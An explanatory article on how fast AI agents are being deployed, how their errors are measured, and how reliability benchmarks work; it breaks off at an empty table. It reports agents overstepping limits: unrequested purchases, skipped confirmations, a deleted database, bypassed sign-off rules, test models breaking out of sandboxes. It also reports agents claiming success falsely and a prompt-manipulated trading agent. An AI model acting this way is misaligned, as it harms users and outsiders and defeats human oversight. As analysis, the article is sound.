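# Mistakes in the rapid deployment of AI agents, and how safe this transition is compared with earlier ones

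## What the concern about rapid deployment claims

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a user's goal by using software tools, with some steps that no person checks. It might book a flight, change a company's code, answer customers or move money. Most agents run on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. People and companies now give agents real work, with access to files, accounts and live systems. Many observers worry that they are doing so before anyone has good ways to prevent or repair the agents' errors.

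A grocery order from 2025 shows how an agent works. OpenAI had released an agent called Operator to subscribers of its US$200 ChatGPT Pro plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the agent uses its own web browser, and its model takes in each page as a screenshot and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. A Washington Post journalist, whose account the NZ Herald reprinted, gave Operator his address and asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. The search required his logins for grocery delivery sites, which also gave Operator access to the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for US$5.99 on a site with a US$20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart. The journalist walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for US$13.19, although he had only asked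 it to find them, and a tip and fees brought the bill to about US$31. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before buying anything, and told him that this time it had fallen short of its safeguards.

A chatbot given the same request would have produced text, and he would have read it, right or wrong, before spending any money. His other test of Operator was closer to this. He asked it to look for a cheaper plan in his internet account, and it reported one at US$13 a month. He was paying US$68, so he checked the browser window and saw that the plan was US$13 less than his current one. Operator had missed a minus sign. The mistake cost him nothing because he checked the answer before anyone acted on it.

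Agents are attractive because they can act without a person approving every step, and this also makes them risky. In Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, a Salesforce scientist gave the example of an agent that could book the flights, restaurants and hotel for a summer holiday, and try another airline if the best flight were full. But the fewer steps a person sees, the less that person can do about a bad one. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three cases. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love to a journalist in 2023, the journalist could close the window. When Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's database in 2025, the founder found out afterwards. And when Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours, the people who lost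 the service had never dealt with the agent.

### Three claims in one

Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) argue in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that competition is pushing AI into use faster than people can control it. People tend to state the concern in a single sentence like this, but it combines three claims that need different evidence.

The simplest claim is that serious mistakes will happen. "Serious" can reasonably mean harm that is large, that reaches people who never used the agent, or that nobody can undo. A thirteen-hour outage meets this definition, while an unwanted US$31 grocery bill does not. A few well-documented cases are enough to establish the claim.

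Saying that serious mistakes will happen faster than safeguards improve is a much stronger claim than saying they will happen. It compares two rates, so no list of accidents can establish it on its own. One would also need to know how much work agents were doing and how safeguards changed over the same period. Even if serious mistakes were fairly common, the claim could still be false if each type of failure became rare soon after people first noticed it.

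Another claim is that conditions are less safe now than in earlier technology transitions, meaning the periods when a new technology went from few users to general use. Even if safeguards for agents lag badly, this claim could be false, because safeguards for earlier technologies may have lagged just as badly. It could also be true while safeguards are catching up, because a transition can start from a worse position than earlier ones and still improve.

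These claims aren't fully separate, since safeguards would have little to fall behind if no serious mistakes happened. But the distinction matters for anyone who has to act, because evidence on the claims arrives at different times. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government that moves early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to those risks.

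People who have voiced some form of the concern include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, both in Scientific American, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in The Siasat Daily's *The AI race is the danger, say the people who built it*. The former Google ethicist Tristan Harris does so in The Indian Express' *‘We need to slow down’* (2026), and the AI critic Gary Marcus in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026). Brianna Rosen of Oxford addresses the comparison with history in Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*. The main doubters are Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who set out their view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* and updated it in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). Their doubts do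 not mean they think agents work well. Both co-wrote *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which documents how often capable agents fail.

### The terms

*Deployment* is the use of an agent on real work, as distinct from training or testing by its developer. The journalist's search counts as deployment, even though OpenAI called Operator a "research preview", because it involved real eggs and a real credit card. Putting a product on sale does not count until someone uses it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes a similar distinction between innovation, the development of products, and adoption, the decision of a person or firm to use one.

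*Autonomy* is how much an agent does between points of human involvement. On the internet-plan task, Operator stopped after thirty seconds to ask for a login. On Instacart it went from searching to paying without stopping, which was more autonomy than its makers had intended. Usually, though, somebody chooses the level. Wang and colleagues treat autonomy as a property of how people set an agent up, so the same model can fail differently on the same task in two configurations. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes a consultant who was helping a company deploy a scheduling agent and added a step that displays the proposed meeting and asks "Are you sure?" That step lowers the agent's autonomy without changing the model. It also takes time, and the Washington Post journalist counted Operator's constant pauses among its biggest limitations.

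*Capability* is what an agent can do at least some of the time. *Reliability* is how consistently and predictably it does it, including under changed conditions. Operator booked the journalist a restaurant table, so it had that capability, but one booking says little about how reliably it would make the next fifty. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task many times and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all the tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. Suppose one agent always succeeds at nine of its ten tasks and always fails at the tenth, while another succeeds at each of the ten tasks nine times out of ten. Both complete 90% of their runs. The first scores 1, and its user can learn to keep the tenth task for a person. The second scores 0.64, and its user has to check everything. A company that gives either agent all ten tasks unchecked creates a *capability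 gap*, the difference between the tasks an agent is given and those it performs dependably.

A *safeguard* is any technical, organisational or legal measure that prevents, limits, detects or repairs an agent's errors. Operator's confirmation step is meant to prevent unwanted purchases. A spending cap on the card would have limited the damage, a log of the agent's actions helps people detect errors, and a saved copy lets them repair some, as checkpoints did after the Replit deletion. Amazon's rule that two people must sign off on changes to live systems is an organisational safeguard, and a law that made companies pay for the damage their agents do would be a legal one. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines the term more narrowly, covering only measures intended to prevent harm. For agents it seems better to include repair, because the harm from an error depends heavily on whether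 the action can be undone. A company can restore a file from a backup, but a bank transfer is much harder to reverse, as an executive at the security company Rubrik pointed out to IT Brew.

None of these measures is certain to work. Operator skipped its confirmation step, and the Kiro agent, which had inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person rule. The *safeguard delay* therefore runs from the first known case of a type of failure to the general use of a measure against it, not to the day someone first announces a fix. If the egg purchase was the first of its type, and payment approvals that an agent cannot skip become standard in 2027, the delay for unrequested purchases would be about two years.

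An *incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused actual harm, and a *near miss* is one in which it could have caused harm but did not. The egg purchase was a small incident. The missing minus sign was a near miss, because if the journalist had told Operator to switch plans straight away, he would have signed up for a deal whose price rose by US$16 after an introductory period. OECD's *Name it to tame it* makes nearly the same distinction between an "AI incident" (actual harm) and an "AI hazard" (potential harm). The harms it lists are injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD also counts harm that an AI system causes indirectly or during its development, so some of its incidents are unrelated to deployment. Near misses merit a separate term because other industries make use of them.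 *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and draws design questions from them, including how to handle near-miss reporting.

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which an error could occur. The unit might be tasks, hours of agent work or connected computers. The *incident rate* is incidents divided by exposure. Aviation regulators have long thought this way: the US target that Rabanser and colleagues cite is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. With invented figures for agents, the arithmetic looks like this:

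- Year 1: 50 incidents in 100,000 tasks, or 5 per 10,000 tasks.
- Year 2: 200 incidents in 1,000,000 tasks, or 2 per 10,000 tasks.

Incidents have quadrupled since last year, while the incident rate has fallen by 60%. The rate is useful to someone deciding whether to give an agent a task, but the people who clean up the damage have four times as many incidents to deal with. The rate also depends on the unit, since agents that take on longer tasks can have more incidents per task and fewer per hour. A rate that ignores severity also counts an unwanted grocery order the same as the ruin of a company.

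Real data rarely allow even this simple calculation. Wang and colleagues collected 695 documented incidents from two public repositories, which gives a numerator but no denominator. They warn that their counts cover only reported failures and don't measure how common such failures are in use.

### Accidents, misuse and test failures

News reports about agents mix together three sorts of event that have different causes. Two labels in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, are mostly enough to tell them apart. Its entry for the egg purchase gives the timing as "post-deployment" and the intent as "unintentional", which describes an *accident*, in which an agent in ordinary use causes harm that nobody wanted. The Indian Express reports another accident from Australia, where a user asked an agent to get him into an exclusive gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking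 software and, without being told to, removed another member from the waitlist to move its user up.

Accidents can usually be stopped at more than one point. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives an older, hypothetical example in which a user tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Several parties could have prevented this, including the developer, who could have made the system more reliable. Either OpenAI or the journalist could likewise have prevented the egg purchase, OpenAI by enforcing the confirmation step and the journalist by removing his saved cards before handing over the logins.

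Deliberate *misuse* occurs when a user wants something harmful and the system does it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that an operator had used its Claude model to run about 300 fake influencer accounts for political ends, though The Siasat Daily cautions that nobody outside the company can verify this. Misuse needs to be treated separately from accidents because the remedies differ. Making an agent more reliable should reduce accidents, but it also makes the agent more useful to someone who means harm.

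A *test failure* happens while a developer is trying out its own system. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had reached systems outside the intended boundaries, according to The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button*. Anthropic and Meta had misconfigured their test environments, so the models could reach the internet. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown vulnerability and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These failures affected outsiders even though no customer had given the agents any work. For example, 15 real systems installed a malicious file that one of Anthropic's agents had placed in a public software library.

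So test failures can be incidents that cause actual harm, but they do not belong in an incident rate for deployed agents. They happen in the developers' own test runs, often with the safety filters off, and counting the harm without counting those runs would inflate the rate.

Some events fit two of these descriptions. Wang and colleagues include a case in which an attacker gained access to a trading agent's dashboard and used deceptive prompts to make the agent send out about US$106,200 in cryptocurrency. This was both misuse by the attacker and a failure of the agent to serve its owner.

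This discussion is mainly about accidents. It also covers misuse and test failures where they are relevant to safeguards, as the tests of summer 2026 are. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

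## How quickly AI agents are being given real work

News about the speed of AI adoption tends to lump together three things: how quickly people gain access to AI tools, how quickly they start using them regularly, and how quickly people and organisations give AI systems autonomy, letting them act without approval for each step. Many surveys would count both a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month and a company whose agent changes its live website overnight as adopters. Only the growth of autonomy measures exposure to agents' errors, because an error that a person catches before it takes effect is at most a near miss.

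The number of people using agents, the number of tasks each person hands over, and the share of tasks that run without approval can grow at very different rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that over a year a firm's agent users increase by 30%, each hands over twice as many tasks, and the share that run without approval rises from 20% to 40%. A survey that counted only users would show 30% growth, while the number of unapproved tasks would have grown by a factor of 1.3 × 2 × 2 = 5.2.

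### Access

Surveys seldom measure access to a technology directly, so the closest measure is the share of people who use it at all. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the use of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, with the early use of personal computers and the internet. It draws on a survey of more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, conducted in August and November 2024. The survey asked workers "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", a question modelled on one that US government surveyors had asked about computers in 1984, and then asked about use outside work. Two years after the release of ChatGPT, 39.6% of respondents used generative AI at work or outside it. Personal computers had reached 20% three years after IBM launched its PC in 1981. The internet reached 20% two years after it opened to commercial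 traffic in 1995, and 60% after seven years.

The latest figure in Bick and colleagues' *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* puts generative AI adoption at 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. This series gives 44.6% and 46.3% for the second half of 2024, five to seven points higher than the original paper, so the two can't be read as one continuous series. But the difference is too small to eliminate AI's lead over the internet.

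Popular charts make AI's lead over earlier technologies look larger. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* reports a poll from December 2025 and January 2026 in which 64% of American adults had used AI tools in the past month. Verasight calculates that AI spread about twice as fast as television did in the 1950s and four times as fast as mobile phones did in the 1990s. Another well-known chart shows how many years each technology took to reach 50 million users.

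Such charts depend on the choice of starting dates. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then, the PC took seven years to reach 20% instead of three. Cost is a bigger problem. Early PC owners had to buy expensive hardware, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription, while anyone with a phone or laptop can use ChatGPT for free. The Decoder also cautions that these differences make direct comparison difficult. In 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, 96.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access, so AI companies could reach people through devices and networks that had taken decades to build. A fixed target of 50 million users also becomes easier to hit as the world's population grows, and someone who signed up once counts the same as someone who works with the tool all day.

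Bick and colleagues' own figures suggest that cost explains much of generative AI's lead over the PC. Outside work, 34% of people used generative AI in 2024, while 5% used a PC at home in 1984. At work, where employers generally bought the computers and both technologies were more or less free to workers, the figures were 27% and 25%.

### Regular use

Workers do not always use the AI tools their employers adopt. According to TechInformed's report on a Federal Reserve staff note, an estimated 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. If the last two figures are comparable, nearly half the people at adopting firms did not use generative AI for work, and the share would be higher if some users worked at other firms.

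By the second quarter of 2026, the share of employed adults who use generative AI for work had risen to 45.2%, according to Bick and colleagues' *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the same survey, reports that 39.2% had used it for work in the past week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, so most work hours still don't involve it. A Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026 similarly found that 50% used AI at work but only 13% used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

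Firms report less AI use than workers do. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey that asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms said they had. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. Weighting firms by their number of employees gives 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses an AI supplement to the same survey.

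These figures depend heavily on wording. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then widened the question to "any business function". Just before the change, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* put the employment-weighted share at 11% and found demand "surprisingly flimsy". AI use can hardly have tripled in a few weeks, so most of the difference between 11% and 32% probably comes from the change in wording. For this reason Poleg, who charts the Census figures, marks the change as a break in the series. Under the new wording the Bureau found growth over the following months, but only among firms with 20 or more employees.

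Most of this use creates little exposure to agents' errors. According to a National Academies summary of the Census supplement, the most common tasks for generative AI were writing or editing (85%) and searching for information or technical help (50%). Two thirds of the firms used AI only to assist with tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. A person still has to send a bad draft before it can do harm, though they may not read it properly first.

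### Autonomy

The broadest survey covering AI agents is McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). It received 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, and 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than US$1 billion in annual revenue. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives the share of respondents who reported scaling agents in each department, which roughly means using them beyond trials. The highest share was 12%, in IT, compared with 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

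Small businesses seem to rely mainly on chatbots. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners. Among those who used AI, 86% relied on standalone chatbots and 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). About 74% of the AI users had no formal policy on how employees should use it, according to *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), also in The Tribune. The respondents had all chosen to take the programme, so they may not be typical.

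Even the McKinsey figures are only indirect evidence of autonomy, because a firm can give an agent to every department and still have an employee sign off on each action. Checking whether people do sign off requires records of agents at work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of these records, some from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and others from agents that customers have built on its models.

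Claude Code users must approve each action by default, but they can switch on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so the second group had reached 750 sessions in five months at most, averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than most, from the start, to let the agent act without approval. Anthropic adds that some of the rise may come from people changing a default they disliked.

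Experienced users still monitored the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving everything in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. This seems plausible, but stepping in helps only if the user is looking at the screen and the damage can be stopped in time or undone.

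The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. That figure then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and brought in many beginners. If beginners are cautious, their arrival can lower average autonomy even while the total amount of unapproved work rises.

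Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by its customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email sent to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement was less common in complex work (67% of actions) than in the simplest tasks (87%). These figures come from one company in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude classified the actions. Anthropic could not see whether a person reviewed the work later, or whether some of the actions were simulated.

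Formal approval can also overstate how much checking people do. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* highlights that users approve 93% of the permission requests they receive. Most requests may be harmless, or people may be clicking without reading, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. The programmer Simon Willison thinks confirmation fatigue is real. In August 2026 he wrote that Claude Code's "auto mode", which replaces step-by-step human approval, is safer than constantly asking people to click "OK", although it would not stop every damaging action.

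### The case for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that organisations limit the speed of adoption, however fast the technology improves. Companies can release a product to everyone at once, but people then need time to change their habits and learn what can go wrong. The essay cites an estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They suggest that generative AI might even have spread more slowly than the PC, if the measure included hours of use and the price of a computer.

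Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which required retraining workers and changing how they were managed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to face similar delays, partly because much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down where an AI system could learn it.

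They expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models are harder to test in advance, and regulators often insist on caution. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how far developers could expand each round of road testing. For less regulated work, they expect the market to encourage caution in part, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth buying.

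One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples also shows that caution in a dangerous field does not always prevent premature deployment. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a signal of little use for an early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool to show why adoption in medicine has to be slow, but hospitals were already using it when its failures came to light.

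### Agents in software work

Software development is the best available test of the argument because it is where agents are most widely used. It accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The sample gives extra weight to jobs with many steps, and coding jobs tend to have many. Much of this is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, since programmers can test code before using it and go back to an earlier version if it fails, and most don't need a regulator's permission to try a new tool.

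Adoption is uneven even in software engineering, where McKinsey's figure is only 10%. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that firms in the top tenth for AI usage generate 8.3 times as much model output per active user as typical firms. A minority of firms therefore seem to be doing a large part of the work with agents, and the average firm's caution is a poor guide to how exposed people are when they depend on that minority.

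The argument is weaker when coding agents have access to live systems. Anthropic found customers using agents to release bug fixes to websites already in public use, among other tasks. Amazon's Kiro agent and Replit's coding agent both did their damage through this sort of access. A hospital usually has to make a separate decision before it adopts a diagnostic tool, which gives managers and regulators a chance to object. But a software firm may adopt an agent to edit code, which is fairly safe, and an engineer can then give it a login to the customer database. This makes the agent's work dangerous, even though the firm may never have made a second decision about it.

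So the slow-adoption argument seems to hold where an organisation has to approve each dangerous use separately. It is much weaker for a general-purpose agent that can move from safe to dangerous work through a change of settings. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves anticipated part of this problem when they warned that if a person must approve every action, people will tend to give approval without properly checking, or a less safe competitor that skips the approvals will win. They recommend other controls instead, such as giving a system only the access it needs, and organisations would have to put these in place before removing the approvals.

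### Which speed is unusual

Access to generative AI has clearly spread faster than access to the PC or the internet did, though much of this lead exists because PCs and the internet were already in place. Regular use at work seems to have grown at an ordinary pace. Generative AI reached about a quarter of workers roughly as long after its launch as the PC did, and they still use it in only a small share of their working hours.

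Growth in autonomy is harder to compare with the past because there is no similar data series for earlier technologies. An office computer in 1984 could not work out how to carry out a vague request and then do it with an employee's login. Self-driving cars are perhaps the closest precedent, and their developers spent two decades extending how far the cars could drive unsupervised. Some Claude Code users were letting an agent work without step-by-step approval within five months of signing up. The comparison is imperfect because the stakes are usually much lower than on a road. Still, the growth of autonomy in software work is probably unusual by historical standards. In most other fields, agents are too new and the data too limited to tell.

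## Why more capable agents still make mistakes

A programmer who switches off step-by-step approval relies on the agent to get a long series of steps right by itself. Suppose a task has *n* steps, a mistake in any of them ruins the result, and the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened on the others. Its chance of completing the task correctly is *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete a ten-step task about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time.

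By the same arithmetic, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate on the hundred-step task to about 90%. But a user who notices the improvement may start assigning thousand-step tasks, which brings the success rate back to 37%. So a better agent can fail as often as its predecessor if people give it longer tasks.

### Checking and retrying

The formula holds only if errors are independent and nobody repairs them, and neither is quite true of real agents. A coding agent can run tests after each change. If the tests catch nine errors in ten and the agent fixes those, a 1% error rate effectively falls to 0.1%, which produces the large gain just described.

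Errors can also make later errors more likely. An agent that misreads the date of a trip may then book the flight, hotel and restaurant for the wrong weekend. Rabanser and colleagues similarly warn that when agents use each other's output, one agent can invent a fact that the others accept as true.

Retrying can fix failures that come from bad luck, provided somebody can tell which attempts worked. If each attempt has a 36.6% chance of success, three independent attempts give a 75% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.634³). Retrying doesn't work if the agent has misunderstood the task, because it will probably misunderstand it again.

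Agents fail some tasks every time and others only sometimes. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could help only with the mixed third. Toloka, a data company with a commercial interest in the subject, found in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* that retries tend to repeat the same wrong answer, that models from rival companies fail the same tasks in the same way, and that agents report success whether or not they succeeded. If these findings hold, asking a second model to check the first one's work will catch fewer errors than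 one might hope.

Retrying is also safe only when earlier attempts have no lasting effects. An agent can rewrite a paragraph ten times without harm, but if it misses the confirmation message for a bank transfer and retries, it may pay twice.

At the same overall error rate, an agent completes more tasks when its errors cluster in certain tasks than when they are spread evenly. An agent that errs on 1% of steps in every task completes about 37% of hundred-step tasks without a mistake. That rises to about 57% if the agent never errs on half its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, although it still gets 99% of steps right overall. Predicting where an agent will fail is therefore important, because a user who knew which half was which could do much better still.

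### METR's time horizon

METR has the best-known measure of how long a task agents can handle. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits an S-shaped logistic curve relating task length to the agent's chance of success. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success, and its 80% time horizon is defined the same way.

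These figures describe how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes may well finish, or fail, in a fraction of that time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 50% horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, meaning that they complete about half of the tasks that take human experts that long. It also found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR's chart put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

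The same model's 80% horizon was only about 3 hours, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Companies that need more reliability therefore have to give it shorter tasks, and few employers would accept even a 20% failure rate from a bookkeeper.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If an agent had a constant chance of error per minute of task length, as in the *p*ⁿ formula, a 16-hour horizon at 50% would imply about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. The actual 80% horizon is 3 hours, presumably because some short tasks are hard for reasons other than length. An S-shaped curve drawn through the 50% and 80% horizons, on a logarithmic time scale, reaches 99% at about 4 minutes. Neither estimate of the 99% horizon is very reliable, but both are far shorter than 16 hours.

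METR attaches several other caveats to its figures:

- Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound and the ratio between the two horizons could be larger.
- The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar growth, but the horizons themselves varied widely.
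- The tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them. Agents do worse on messier work, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.
- The professionals were new to each task. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, while someone who knew the project might need less.

The estimates also change with METR's methods. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Its page lists no horizon for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

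*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" in a different sense, and their main finding is that it has improved only a little. METR's agents became more reliable in that they succeeded more often on tasks of a given length. Rabanser and colleagues ask whether an agent that succeeds 80% of the time does so in a way that people can anticipate.

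### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their dimensions from engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power. *Consistency* means behaving the same way when given the same task again. *Robustness* means coping with changed conditions. *Predictability* means the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it will succeed. *Safety*, in their narrow sense, means failures are rare and have mild effects.

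They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Six came from OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.5 and two settings of GPT-5.2), four from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash) and five from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7). Each model attempted two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to book, change or cancel flights. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

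The team tested each agent on the same tasks under several conditions. They ran every task repeatedly without changes, then used GPT-4o to reword the instructions with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also made a fifth of the agent's tool calls fail and changed details such as date formats and data field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to check the records for broken rules and judge how serious each violation was.

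**Consistency.** The outcome score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, with *p* again the share of a task's runs that succeed. For each task this equals 1 minus the variance of the results, *p*(1 − *p*), divided by the largest possible variance, 0.25. Suppose an airline's agent handles the same refund request five times:

- It approves the refund every time, or refuses it every time: the score is 1.
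- It gets the request right four times out of five: (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.
- It gets it right three times out of five: (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04.

The full consistency score also covers how much the agent's actions and costs vary between runs. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, which is why Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.761 for outcome consistency in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* despite an accuracy of 20.5%. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order.

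The **robustness** score is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. Most models stayed accurate when tool calls failed or data formats changed. Rewording the tasks reduced accuracy more, especially on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may search for the wrong thing. On τ-bench, most of the leading models handled rewording well, probably because the airline's systems allow only a few valid actions.

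The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) over all tasks. An agent can score badly because it is overconfident on average, or because it reports much the same confidence on every task, so its user can't tell which results to check. Newer models are less overconfident, but on GAIA they are not noticeably better at identifying their own failures, and some are worse.

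Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, with no sign of doubt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. The chatbot only gave advice, but an equally overconfident agent could have issued the refund.

**Safety.** The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. Each run that breaks a rule gets a severity of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high), based on its worst violation. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the agent broke a rule in 6.4% of runs, with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score is 1 − (0.064 × 0.6) ≈ 0.962. That average means at least a fifth of the rule-breaking runs included a high-severity violation, because the others score at most 0.5. Across all models, the most common violation was a money error,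 such as charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety, which they prefer to treat as a separate condition that an agent has to meet, because rare disasters barely change an average. An agent that does something catastrophic in one run out of a hundred and is otherwise faultless has a safety score of 0.99. If safety counted for a quarter of the total, the disasters would lower the total by only 0.0025. But the safety score is also an average, so an agent that commits a trivial violation, with a severity of 0.25, in four runs out of a hundred also scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25). Anyone choosing between these two agents needs to see frequency and severity separately.

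### How much reliability has improved

The table includes Google's results from Princeton's *Provider* and GPT-5.5's GAIA results from Princeton's *Agent*. The figures for GPT-5.2 come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Tasks | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability | Safety (separate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
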